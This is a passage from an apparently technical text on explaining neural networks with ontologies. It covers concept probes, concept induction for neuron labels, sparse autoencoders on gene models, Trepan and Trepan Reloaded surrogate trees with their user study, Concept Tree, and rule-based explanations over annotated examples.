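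de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also trained separate image classifiers to recognise the same concepts directly from the drawings. With few labelled examples, the probes were usually more accurate. This is fairly good evidence that the networks had already done part of the work of recognising these concepts.

They then asked for justifications for 1,000 drawings per network, all showing the type of train that the network was trained to recognise. For 85.5%, 94.2% and 90.6% of the drawings, depending on the network, every justification relied only on concepts that the probes had identified and that were true of the drawing. The test does not cover trains that a network wrongly accepts, where a developer most wants an explanation.

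### Searching for a concept that fits a unit

With a probe, the builder has to choose a concept first and then look for it in the network. *Concept induction*, also called class expression learning, starts from a set of inputs and searches the ontology for a concept that describes them. It needs a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and an ontology K that contains facts about all of them. The aim is a class expression E that K entails for every example in P and for none in N. Often no expression achieves this, so the search ranks candidates by a score such as coverage:

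coverage(E) = (positives that E covers + negatives that E excludes) / (all examples).

Sarker and colleagues give a small example with three photographs of outdoor warehouses as positives and three of indoor warehouses as negatives:

| Photograph | Objects on its list |
|---|---|
| p₁ (outdoor) | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| p₂ (outdoor) | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
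| p₃ (outdoor) | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| n₁ (indoor) | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| n₂ (indoor) | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| n₃ (indoor) | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

A typical search begins with ⊤, which covers everything, and makes it more specific step by step, keeping the candidates that score well. Some candidates for these photographs score as follows:

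| Class expression | Positives covered | Negatives excluded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃contains.Box | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| ∃contains.Truck | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.67 |
| ∃contains.Door | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 |
| ∃contains.Road | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| ∃contains.Transitway | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

Sarker and colleagues used a program called DL-Learner, which returned ten solutions, including "contains a window", "contains a building" and ∀contains.¬Floor, which means that nothing in the photograph is a floor. The last is a solution only if the program treats each list of objects as complete, since otherwise a photograph might contain an unlisted floor.

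Six photographs cannot settle which of the ten solutions matters. The sorting into indoor and outdoor scenes also came from the data set's own labels, standing in for a network's output. The example therefore demonstrates the search, but it is not evidence about any network. (The use of such searches to describe a whole model's behaviour comes later.)

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied the search to single units of a real network. They trained an image network to distinguish ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and examined the 64 neurons of a late layer. For each neuron, they did the following:

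1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and note the neuron's highest activation.
2. Put photographs that reach at least 80% of this maximum into P, and those that reach at most 20% into N.
3. Search for the class expression with the best coverage. The ontology is a hierarchy of about two million concepts drawn from Wikipedia, and the photographs' object lists connect them to it.
4. Use the result as a search term on Google Images and give 80% of the photographs found to the network.
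5. Accept the label if at least 80% of these photographs activate the neuron.
6. Use the remaining photographs for a statistical test of whether the neuron responds more strongly to its own label than to the labels of other neurons.

For neuron 1, the search returned "crosswalk" with a coverage of 0.994. Of 186 new photographs of crosswalks, 165 (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of the photographs found with other labels. In the final test, 43 of 47 crosswalk photographs activated it. The average activation was 4.17 for the crosswalk photographs and 0.67 for the others.

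Fifty neurons responded to at least one photograph. The best label for each had a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 of these labels passed the check in step 5. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new photographs found with it activated its neuron.

The formula partly explains this. Few photographs come close to a neuron's maximum, so the negatives greatly outnumber the positives. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, an expression that is true of no photograph covers no positives, excludes all 990 negatives and scores 0.99. A builder should therefore look separately at how many positives an expression covers and how many negatives it excludes, and shouldn't show users a label that nobody has checked on new inputs.

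The check also seems weaker than described, because a label appears to pass if the neuron responds at all to enough photographs. Dalal and colleagues count a neuron as activated above 80% of its maximum, but their figures do not fit this threshold. For neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", 56% of the other photographs in the final test count as activating it, yet their median activation is 0.33, against 4.42 for skyscrapers. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, a follow-up study by Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), lists the percentages from step 5 under "above zero".

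Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of finding labels. GPT-4, given object lists from the positive photographs and from a sample of the negative ones, produced passing labels for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for concept induction. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to a list of 20,000 common English words, produced passing labels for 8. Dalal and colleagues still ranked concept induction first, partly because it found 19 different labels, compared with 14 for GPT-4 and 5 for CLIP-Dissect. GPT-4 often named whole scenes, such as "Kitchen" and "Street Scene", which are close to the network's own output classes. Such labels explain little about how the network reaches its output, so counting different labels is reasonable, but it rewards variety over accuracy.

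In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and photograph collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test. Six of the 32 neurons were labelled "snowy mountain". The neurons still responded to many photographs found with other labels, from 23% for the crosswalk neuron to 78% for one labelled "fence".

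### From a label to a claim about one photograph

A neuron is a poor skyscraper detector if it responds to nearly all skyscrapers but also to half of everything else. The follow-up study by Dalal and colleagues tries two remedies, raising the threshold and requiring several neurons to respond at once. A neuron labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway, responds to 85% of other photographs but exceeds 60% of its maximum for only 3% of them. Each of three skyscraper neurons exceeds 20% of its maximum for 21% to 27% of other photographs, but all three do so together for only 3%. Both remedies also miss more real skyscrapers, so anyone building an explanation needs to know the rates of false positives and misses at the threshold it will use.

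Dalal and colleagues misinterpret these percentages, which they call error margins. A neuron labelled "buffet" exceeds 20% of its maximum activation for 12.4% of photographs without a buffet, and they conclude that a buffet detected this way is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of non-buffet photographs that activate the neuron, and the user needs the share of activations that come from non-buffet photographs. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 photographs show a buffet and the neuron responds to all 100. It also responds to 12.4% of the other 9,900, or about 1,225 photographs, so about 92% of its roughly 1,325 detections are wrong. An explanation that reports concepts from activations has to account for how common each concept is.

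Software for such searches has improved since DL-Learner, whose last release was in 2021. *Ontolearn* (Demir, Baci and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library with nine newer learning algorithms and two from DL-Learner. The library can query a remote database when the facts do not fit into memory, and it uses a language model to turn the resulting class expressions into sentences. Keeping each class expression next to its sentence is sensible, because rewording can easily lose a "not" or an "only".

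### Ontology terms for the learned features of biological models

Networks often spread one concept over many units and use one unit for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to separate them. It turns the activations x of one layer into a longer list h, in which only a few entries may differ from zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = TopK(W₁(x − μ) + b), x̂ = W₂h + μ.

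TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and μ is the average activation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers call the entries of h "features", but we call them "learned features" here because they are not input variables.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models that learned from records of gene activity in about 30 million cells each. In Geneformer, each layer has 1,152 activations, from which the autoencoder makes 4,608 learned features with at most 32 active at once. He labelled them with terms from the Gene Ontology and four other databases, which cover pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation:

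1. Take the 20 genes for which the learned feature has the highest average activation.
2. Count how many of them belong to a given term, such as cell division.
3. Calculate how probable an overlap of at least this size would be by chance.
4. Keep the improbable overlaps, with a correction for the number of tests that aims to hold false matches to 5% of those reported.

For step 3, let N be the number of genes in all, K the number that belong to the term, n = 20, and m the overlap found. Fisher's exact test gives the probability as

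P(overlap ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(K, j) · C(N − K, n − j) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 100 of 2,000 genes belong to a term, we would expect one among 20 random genes. An overlap of eight has a probability of about two in a million.

In Geneformer, 43,241 of 82,525 learned features (52.4%) matched at least one term, as did 7,595 of 24,527 (31.0%) in scGPT. One Geneformer feature, for example, is most active for CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that control cell division. Geneformer's matched features have about eight terms each on average, so someone still has to choose among them to label a feature.

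The percentages should be compared with a baseline. Kendiukhov compares the learned features with the directions that a standard linear method, singular value decomposition (SVD), finds in the same activations. Of the 189 learned features that lie close to one of these directions, 14.3% matched a term, compared with 52.5% of the rest. This suggests that the autoencoder finds structure that the linear method misses, but 189 is a small and unusual group. A stricter baseline would apply the same four steps to groups of genes that tend to be active together in the raw data, without any model. Genes in the same pathway are often active together, so these groups would also match many terms. The model's match rate would be informative only if it were higher than theirs.

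Match counts also depend on the number of learned features, because a model with more of them has more chances to match something. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026), which covers models of tissue images, therefore clusters every model's learned features into the same number of groups before comparing models. Without a step like this, Geneformer would probably seem to cover more of the Gene Ontology than scGPT just because it has over three times as many learned features.

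### Building the network in the shape of the ontology

A developer can also build the ontology's structure into the network before training. *Semantic Artificial Neural Networks* describes an algorithm that first matches the dataset's input variables and outputs to concepts in the ontology. It then repeatedly adds the concepts that the ontology connects to those already in the network, keeping the same connections. The added concepts become the hidden layers.

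The best-known examples come from biology. DCell (2018) predicts the growth of yeast cells using the Gene Ontology, and P-NET (2021) predicts how advanced a prostate cancer is using a database of pathways. Genes are the inputs of both. In a network of DCell's kind, each concept c has its own group of units with activations

h_c = f(W_c · [activations of c's genes and of the concepts directly below c] + b_c),

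where f is a fixed non-linear function. Where the ontology has no link, the network has no connection. The gene RAD51, which helps to repair broken DNA, can influence the output only through DNA repair and the other concepts it belongs to. No search for labels is necessary, since every group of units has a name from the start, and an explanation can list the groups that contributed most to a prediction.

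But the name guarantees only where a group's input comes from. The network is trained to predict correctly, not to measure DNA repair faithfully, so a group labeled "DNA repair" in an explanation may encode anything that can be calculated from its genes, such as a general sign of stress in the cell.

### Concepts that a network contains but does not use

All these mappings face the objection that a concept may be readable from a network that does not use it. If the probes in the train experiment were replaced with equally accurate classifiers that take only the drawing as input, the reasoner would produce almost the same justifications. These would be correct about the train but contain no information about the network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite acknowledge that their justifications do not necessarily show how a network reaches its output, and call them plausible accounts of how it might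 have done so.

One safeguard is a control task, which tests how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn labels. In work on language, a researcher gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe is 97% accurate for a real concept and 93% accurate for the arbitrary labels, it can learn almost anything from these activations, so the 97% is little evidence that they encode the concept. If it is only 60% accurate for the arbitrary labels, the activations probably contain the concept in an accessible form, though the network may not use it.

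The train experiment has a natural control of this kind. de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a concept C₁ relevant to an output C₂ if some facts A, consistent with C₁(x), entail C₂(x) only once C₁(x) is added. For instance, FreightTrain is relevant to TypeB because a train known to be long is certainly of type B once we learn that it carries freight. Having a wagon with an open roof is relevant to none of the three types. Such wagons are visible in the drawings, but the probes could not detect this concept in any of the networks, so they cannot simply detect whatever is in the picture.

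The result for LongTrain is harder to interpret. The concept is not relevant to type C, but a probe could read it from the type C network, apparently because most type C trains in the training data were long. The network may have learned length as a shortcut, which would be a fault worth reporting, or it may encode length without using it. The probe result does not distinguish between these cases.

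An intervention can test whether the network uses train length. The researcher changes the activations so that the probe no longer finds LongTrain, changing as little else as possible, and then runs the remaining layers. If the output changes, the network was using length.

Kendiukhov intervened in this way on 50 well-labelled features in one layer of Geneformer. He set each feature to zero and compared the change in the model's output for genes that belong to the feature's term with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. This is evidence that the model uses these features. Some of the effect follows from the procedure, though, because each feature is labelled from the genes for which it is most active, and removing it affects those genes most directly. The same experiment on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, with none of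 the 50 above 2. That result may be too low, because Kendiukhov no longer had the measured gene activity and gave the model the same value for every gene.

He also tested what the labels mean, using data from 100 laboratory experiments that each suppressed one gene. In 92 of them, at least one learned feature in Geneformer changed. For 48 of the suppressed genes, a database lists the other genes they control. The responding features matched that list for only 3 of the 48, and for 5 when the autoencoder was trained on cells from more tissues. The database is incomplete, so the true figure may be higher. On this evidence, a Gene Ontology label shows which genes the model groups together, but it doesn't support the claim that the model has learned which gene controls which.

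For ontology-shaped networks, the corresponding test is to shuffle the ontology. The researcher keeps the number of concepts, layers and connections, assigns genes to concepts at random, trains several such networks and compares them with the real one. If the shuffled networks predict equally well, any advantage over an ordinary network comes from having fewer connections, not from the biology, and good predictions are no evidence that the units represent the concepts they are named after. The researcher should also compare the explanations. If the concept named DNA repair still ranks among the most important when it contains random genes, its rank comes from its position in the network, such as a short path to the output.

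## Explaining a whole model with a decision tree that prefers general concepts

Once a table's columns are mapped to concepts in an ontology, the ontology can influence which columns an explanation mentions. Confalonieri and colleagues used this approach in Trepan Reloaded, the algorithm that produced the loan trees described earlier. It imitates a model with a decision tree and favours columns whose concepts are general. It builds on Trepan, an older algorithm that does not use an ontology.

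### How Trepan grows a tree

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik presented Trepan in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Trepan uses the trained network as an oracle, submitting any input, real or invented, and receiving the network's output. An ordinary tree-learning program has only the cases in the data file, so it has few left to learn from deep in the tree.

Take the invented bank from the first section. Suppose its model refuses 75 of 1,000 applicants. Of these, 25 have a credit history (out of 850) and asked for too much, and 50 have none (out of 150) and are single. Trepan would proceed like this:

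1. Submit all 1,000 applications to the model and record its outputs. The tree will learn to imitate these outputs, not to predict who repays a loan.
2. Find the question that best separates refused from granted applications. Suppose it is whether the applicant has a credit history.
3. Decide which of the two new nodes to expand first. Trepan scores each node n by f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the model. If both nodes predict "granted", the score is 0.85 × 25/850 = 0.025 for applicants with a credit history and 0.15 × 50/150 = 0.05 for the others. Trepan expands the second node first because it contains more of the tree's errors, although fewer applicants reach it.
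4. Add cases to that node if it has too few. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000, so Trepan would invent 850 more applicants without a credit history and have the model label them. Each invented applicant has to satisfy the node's constraints, which are the answers on the path from the root.
5. Find the best question for the node, here whether the applicant is married, and add two child nodes.
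6. Turn a node into a leaf when nearly all its cases get the same output. In Craven and Shavlik's settings, Trepan has to be 95% confident that at least 95% of them do. It also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, which they set at 15 internal nodes.

A question can combine several conditions. The answer to an m-of-n question is yes if at least m of its n conditions hold, such as at least two of "has a credit history", "is married" and "is not self-employed". To build one, Trepan starts with the best single condition and tries adding others. These questions keep the tree small, but they are harder to read, especially when the answer is no.

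To invent an applicant, Trepan draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. It therefore ignores connections between features and may combine a tiny income with an enormous loan. The model's output for such an applicant may mean little, but it still affects the choice of questions. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real cases that they had held back from training, so their results include any harm done this way:

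| Data | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree learned from the data (C4.5) | Trepan tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA regions that start the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

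The Trepan trees were more accurate than the trees learned directly from the data, though for promoters the difference could be due to chance. They were also smaller, averaging 10 internal nodes for protein-coding DNA, compared with 155 for the trees learned directly.

### Adding the ontology

Trepan Reloaded changes how the algorithm chooses a question. Confalonieri and colleagues start from information gain, which measures how much a question reduces the uncertainty about the output. (Craven and Shavlik used a variant called gain ratio.) The uncertainty in a set of cases S is its entropy,

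H(S) = −Σ_c (|S_c| / |S|) · log₂(|S_c| / |S|),

where S_c is the subset with output c. The entropy is 0 if all cases have the same output, and 1 if two outputs are equally common. The information gain of a feature X is

IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ_j (|S_j| / |S|) · H(S_j),

where S_j is the subset in which X has its j-th value. For the bank's 1,000 applicants, H(S) is 0.384, and credit history has a gain of 0.084. Suppose the model refuses 60 of 400 single applicants and 15 of 600 married ones. Marital status then has a gain of only 0.039, so credit history comes first.

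Trepan Reloaded reduces the gain of features with specific concepts. It measures how specific a concept is by its information content. Computational linguists usually calculate this quantity from how often a term occurs in a collection of texts, treating rare terms as more informative. Confalonieri and colleagues calculate it from the ontology T instead:

IC(X) = 1 − log|subConcepts(X)| / log|sub(T)|.

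Here sub(T) is the set of all concepts and class expressions that occur in the ontology's rules, together with ⊤ and the empty concept ⊥. The set subConcepts(X) contains those that X subsumes, including X itself and ⊥. The changed gain is

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) · IG(X, S) if 0 < IC(X) < 1, and 0 otherwise.

A feature that is missing from the ontology has an IC of 0 by definition, so its changed gain is also 0.

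For the loan ontology shown earlier, Confalonieri and colleagues count 13 subconcepts in all, of which 12 fall under Entity and 2 under LoanApplicant. The last column below shows what happens to features that all have a gain of 0.20:

| Concept | Subconcepts | IC | 1 − IC | Changed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 12 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Gender | 4 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| LoanApplicant | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

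They print 0.04 for Entity, but the formula gives 0.03. Their definition of sub(T) in fact yields 14 expressions for this ontology, which would change the values only slightly, to 0.06 for Entity and 0.74 for LoanApplicant.

The factor 1 − IC(X) equals log|subConcepts(X)| / log|sub(T)|. The denominator is the same for every feature, so their relative weights depend only on how many subconcepts each concept has. Gender has four subconcepts, which gives it exactly twice the weight of a concept with only ⊥ below it. If isMarried is such a concept, it is chosen before Gender only if its information gain is more than twice Gender's.

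The number of subconcepts also depends on how much detail the ontology's builder has added. If the builder adds two more concepts under Gender, its weight rises from 2 to about 2.6 times that of isMarried. This may change the tree, so two builders who both describe the domain correctly can get different explanations of the same network.

The algorithm only changes which columns the tree splits on and in what order. It does not replace specific terms with general ones, such as by merging Gender and isMarried into a single split on personal qualities.

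### The cost in fidelity

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the method on a public set of loan applications and on the Cleveland heart-disease data, which Craven and Shavlik had also used. They trained a neural network on each dataset and wrote an ontology of about 30 concepts for each domain. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with the ontology, and another three in the same sizes without it.

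With the ontology, average fidelity fell from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease. The heart data cover only 303 patients, so one percentage point is three patients at most. Craven and Shavlik's trees reached 94.1% on the same data, which suggests that the network and settings matter more than the ontology. Accuracy fell more, from 82.43% to 80.87% for loans and from 86.02% to 82.80% for heart disease. An earlier version of the paper, *An Ontology-based Approach to Explaining Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), reports almost the same accuracy figures but with the two data sets swapped.

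The earlier version argues that anyone who uses a surrogate has already accepted some mismatch with the model, so losing another percentage point of fidelity is worthwhile if people understand the tree much better. This is reasonable if the additional errors are spread over all kinds of cases, but average fidelity does not show whether they are.

In the bank example, a tree with a single leaf that predicts "granted" matches the model on 925 of 1,000 applicants. This tree has about the same fidelity (92.5%) as the published loan trees, but it contains no reasons and is wrong about every refused applicant, including Anna. A builder should therefore report fidelity separately for refused and granted applications.

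### The user study

Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees in an online study with 63 volunteers, 34 of whom saw loan trees and 29 heart trees. The small trees had up to 10 internal nodes, the medium ones 11 to 20 and the large ones 21 to 30. Nobody knew which trees the researchers had built with an ontology. The participants did four tasks:

- **Classification:** use the tree to find the output for a fully described case, such as a man with two children and a yearly income above €50,000.
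- **Inspection:** decide whether a statement about the tree is true, such as the earlier example about a man's education and his eligibility for a loan.
- **Comparison:** look at two trees of the same size, one of each kind, and rate which is easier to understand.
- **Empowerment:** find an action, if there is one, that would change the outcome for a given person.

In the first two tasks, each participant worked with all six trees from one domain and rated their own confidence and the tree's understandability from 1 to 5. These are the averages:

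| Task | Measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| | Time | 43.25 s | 24.29 s |
| | Confidence | 4.38 | 4.56 |
| | Understandability | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Inspection | Correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| | Time | 28.35 s | 21.25 s |
| | Confidence | 4.10 | 4.36 |
| | Understandability | 3.83 | 4.20 |
| Empowerment | Correct answers | 49% | 67% |
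| | Time | 117.46 s | 57.83 s |

In the comparison task, participants generally preferred the trees built with the ontology. The preference was clear for small and medium trees, but for large trees it was clear only in the loan domain. The improvement in correct answers to the empowerment questions was statistically significant only for loans, although participants found correct answers faster in both domains.

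The average times need some caution. For Trepan trees in the classification task, the standard deviation was 65 seconds, more than the average, so a few people probably took very long or left the screen. Confalonieri and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of such cases, and the advantage remained. The 2019 version gives different averages for the inspection task, 35.90 and 26.55 seconds, but the difference is in the same direction.

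The ontology trees were also slightly simpler, which could have made them easier. Confalonieri and colleagues measured the complexity of a tree with n leaves and b branches, counted along all paths from the root to the leaves, as

U(n, b) = α · n/5 + (1 − α) · b/25,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two counts. The average was 2.63 with the ontology and 2.89 without it for loans, and 3.46 and 3.56 for heart disease. They included this measure as a separate variable in their statistical models. More complex trees led to more mistakes, but the ontology still had a positive effect. Tree size therefore does not seem to explain the result.

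This control does not cover the content of the trees. The ontology trees use different features from the trees they were compared with, and some of these features may be easier to use for reasons unrelated to generality. A yes-or-no question about gender, for instance, is simpler than a threshold on income. The study also had only one pair of trees for each size and domain, six pairs in all, and its statistical models account for differences between people but not between individual trees. The study is therefore good evidence that people found these ontology trees easier, but weaker evidence that Trepan Reloaded generally produces easier trees. Confalonieri (2020) published the answers and scripts in *Understandability of Global Post-hoc Explanations of Black-box Models*, so other researchers can test how much the result depends on individual trees.

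The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, but they did not know which trees used the ontology, so they could hardly have favoured those trees out of loyalty. Of the participants, 28 had a doctorate and 47 already knew something about decision trees. Loan applicants and heart patients will usually know less, so they might benefit more from a clearer tree, or might struggle with both kinds.

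### Understanding the tree and understanding the model

The study counted an answer as correct if it was correct about the tree. A user wants to know about the network, so misreading the tree and the tree's own errors both matter. For loans, we can combine them roughly. With two possible outputs, a reader predicts the network correctly if both the reading and the tree are right, or if both are wrong. If these errors are independent, a reader of a Trepan tree would be right about the network in

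0.87 × 0.9275 + 0.13 × 0.0725 ≈ 82%

of cases, and a reader of a Trepan Reloaded tree in

0.94 × 0.9264 + 0.06 × 0.0736 ≈ 88%.

The same calculation for heart disease gives 79% and 84%. So for predicting outputs, the gain in readability appears to outweigh the loss of fidelity.

But a tree built with the loan ontology can mislead a user who wants to know which features the model relies on. The ontology lacks credit history and education, so both had a changed gain of zero and could not appear in the tree. Someone can glance at such a tree and correctly answer "false" to the statement about education, but that answer may be wrong for the network. Missing features make such questions easier, which may explain some of the higher scores in the inspection task.

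At the invented bank, credit history has the largest information gain, but without a concept it drops out of the tree, and marital status may become the top feature. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the bank mainly looks at whether people are married. The tree could also suggest only marriage to Anna, even though the model would grant her loan if she instead built up a credit history and kept the amount within the limit.

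In the published small loan tree, gender is the first question. Confalonieri and colleagues explain that its concept is more abstract than those of isMarried and isSelfEmployed, which gives it a higher weight. They also suggest using extracted trees to detect bias, and mention gender as a possible example. Favoring abstract concepts conflicts with detecting bias, because readers usually take the first question in a tree to be the most important, and here its position depends partly on the ontology. An auditor could suspect discrimination because Gender has many subconcepts, or overlook it because the sensitive feature has none.

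A builder can reduce these problems by checking before extraction that every column has a concept. A feature without a concept could also get the weight of a very specific concept instead of zero, so that it can still appear in the tree if the model relies on it heavily. The builder can also grow an ordinary Trepan tree from the same network for comparison. If credit history appears in that tree but not in the ontology tree, the builder should tell the user. An audit should start from the ordinary tree, because generality does not affect which questions it contains.

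### Whether general concepts are easier

Trepan Reloaded assumes that people understand general concepts better than specific ones. Confalonieri and colleagues support this with a 1976 study of natural categories by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and others. But that study is best known for finding that people do best with categories of medium generality. For example, they recognise and name something as a chair more readily than as furniture or as a kitchen chair. The formula instead gives a concept more weight the more general it is, so the highest weight goes to Entity, a concept that gives a loan applicant no information.

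A table rarely has a column that maps to Entity, so the algorithm mostly chooses between moderately specific concepts, and for those the assumption may be good enough. The user study does not test it separately, though, because the trees differ in their features and structure as well as in generality. A more direct test would show people the same tree and vary only the labels, for example "has a heart condition" or "has angina". Which level of generality suits which reader is discussed later, as part of designing the whole explanation system.

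### Grouping features before growing the tree

*Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) uses concepts differently, to deal with features that carry nearly the same information. An ordinary surrogate may pick one of these features almost at random, which makes that feature look more important than the others. Concept Tree therefore sorts the features into groups, called concepts, before growing the tree. Each feature belongs to exactly one concept.

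An expert can define the groups, or a program can form them from correlations. The program adds a feature to a group only if its correlation with every feature already there is at least a threshold ε in absolute value. A feature that fits nowhere forms a group of its own. At each node, Concept Tree then does the following:

1. For each group, find the best m-of-n question that uses only features from that group.
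2. Calculate the information gain of each of these questions.
3. Use the question with the highest gain.

A node can therefore test several employment figures together, but it cannot combine them with house prices. The rest of the procedure follows Trepan.

Renard and colleagues tested this on FRED-MD, a collection of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether unemployment would fall compared with the month before. It was right in 82% of cases. For the expert groups they used the eight categories in the collection's documentation, such as the labour market and housing. For the automatic groups they set ε to 0.9. The surrogates had at most ten nodes and the following average fidelity, with the standard deviation over five test runs:

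| Question type | Trepan | Concept Tree, expert groups | Concept Tree, correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 74% ± 7 | 65% ± 9 | 71% ± 6 |
| 3-of-3 | 72% ± 6 | 76% ± 4 | 75% ± 5 |
| 5-of-5 | 71% ± 4 | 73% ± 2 | 71% ± 8 |

The results vary too much to rank the methods, as Renard and colleagues acknowledge. Each surrogate also disagrees with the forest in about a quarter of cases or more, so none can reliably explain a single prediction.

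The drop to 65% in the first row is probably because Concept Tree may use each group only once on a path from root to leaf. After one question about the labour market, the path cannot contain another. Grouping itself does not restrict the choice at a node when each question has only one condition, because the best question across all the groups is also the best question overall. Renard and colleagues say the once-per-path limit is probably too severe.

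The groups do make the trees easier to summarise. In the top three nodes of the Trepan tree, eight of the nine variables concern the labour market, but a reader has to work this out from their names. The tree with expert groups has a labour-market question at the root. In the Trepan tree, one branch uses the growth of civilian employment and another uses the growth of employment outside farming. The correlation groups put these two variables together, which suggests that they are interchangeable and that the difference between the branches doesn't matter.

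Unlike Trepan Reloaded, Concept Tree does not exclude features that lack a concept or favor general concepts. Credit history could form its own group and be considered for splits on the same terms as other groups. But the groups are flat lists without a hierarchy or rules, so Concept Tree uses much less of what an ontology can provide. Groups based on correlation also have no names, so someone has to name each one. Economic experts judged whether the trees were understandable, but Renard and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unclear whether grouping helps people as much as the preference for general concepts seemed to in Confalonieri and colleagues' study.

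### Later work on surrogate trees

Much of the work that followed Trepan concerns the trees themselves rather than ontologies. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) lists versions of Trepan that predict numbers instead of classes, use fuzzy conditions or generate the artificial cases differently. A later method, *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025), explains a whole model by building on explanations of single samples.

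*Towards Knowledge-driven Distillation and Explanation of Black-box Models*, a later paper by some of the researchers behind Trepan Reloaded, discusses that method together with perceptron connectives, which extend description logic. A perceptron connective defines a class by giving each condition a weight and including everything for which the weights of the satisfied conditions add up to at least a threshold. Trepan's m-of-n questions are the special case in which every condition has weight 1 and the threshold is m. A builder could use such a connective to write a question from the tree as a concept in the ontology, and a reasoner could then compare it with the other concepts.

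Instability is a problem for all these methods. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), which deals with image networks, mentions an earlier system whose trees changed structure with the amount of training data. Trees from Trepan and its descendants also vary because these methods generate some of their cases at random. To check for this, a builder can grow several trees from the same model with different random samples before showing one to users. If the first question differs between trees, users should not treat it as the model's main criterion.

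## Explaining a whole model with rules over annotated examples

Trepan and its descendants need features that make sense as questions, such as whether an applicant is married. A model that takes sound recordings or photographs has no such features, but people can describe what some of them contain. *Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries*, by Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, uses such descriptions to produce global explanations. The method runs the model on annotated examples and searches for rules, written in the vocabulary of an ontology, that pick out the examples the model puts in one class. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations of Machine Learning Classifiers using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) is an earlier account of the same approach.

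### The explanation dataset

Liartis and colleagues call the set of annotated examples an *explanation dataset*. It consists of a mapping M, which links the name of each example to its raw data, and a knowledge base S, whose TBox and ABox describe the examples. The model receives only the raw data, while the search for rules uses only the descriptions and the model's outputs. The names of the model's classes must not occur in S, or a rule could explain a class by the class itself.

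Their running example is a model that takes a recording of a person's cough and predicts whether the person should seek medical advice. Doctors have described the recordings of five patients in clinical terms (dyspnoea is shortness of breath):

| Patient | Recorded findings | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | sore throat | no medical advice |
| p2 | dyspnoea | no medical advice |
| p3 | sore throat, dyspnoea | medical advice |
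| p4 | sore throat, dry cough | medical advice |
| p5 | sore throat, loose cough | medical advice |

The ABox has an individual for every finding. For p4, it contains hasFinding(p4, s5), SoreThroat(s5), hasFinding(p4, s6) and DryCough(s6). The TBox has six axioms, based on SNOMED CT:

- DryCough ⊑ Cough and LooseCough ⊑ Cough
- Cough ⊑ LungFinding and Dyspnoea ⊑ LungFinding
- LungFinding ⊑ Finding and SoreThroat ⊑ Finding

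The examples that the model F puts in the class form the positive set:

pos = {a : F(M(a)) = MedicalAdvice} = {p3, p4, p5}.

### Four rules for the cough model

An explanation rule has a list of conditions on the left and the class on the right, as in

hasFinding(x, y), SoreThroat(y), hasFinding(x, z), LungFinding(z) → MedicalAdvice(x).

In words, if a patient has a sore throat and a lung finding, the model recommends medical advice. The conditions form a conjunctive query q with x as the answer. We can therefore judge the rule by comparing the query's certain answers, cert(q), with the positive set:

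- recall = |cert(q) ∩ pos| / |pos|
- precision = |cert(q) ∩ pos| / |cert(q)|
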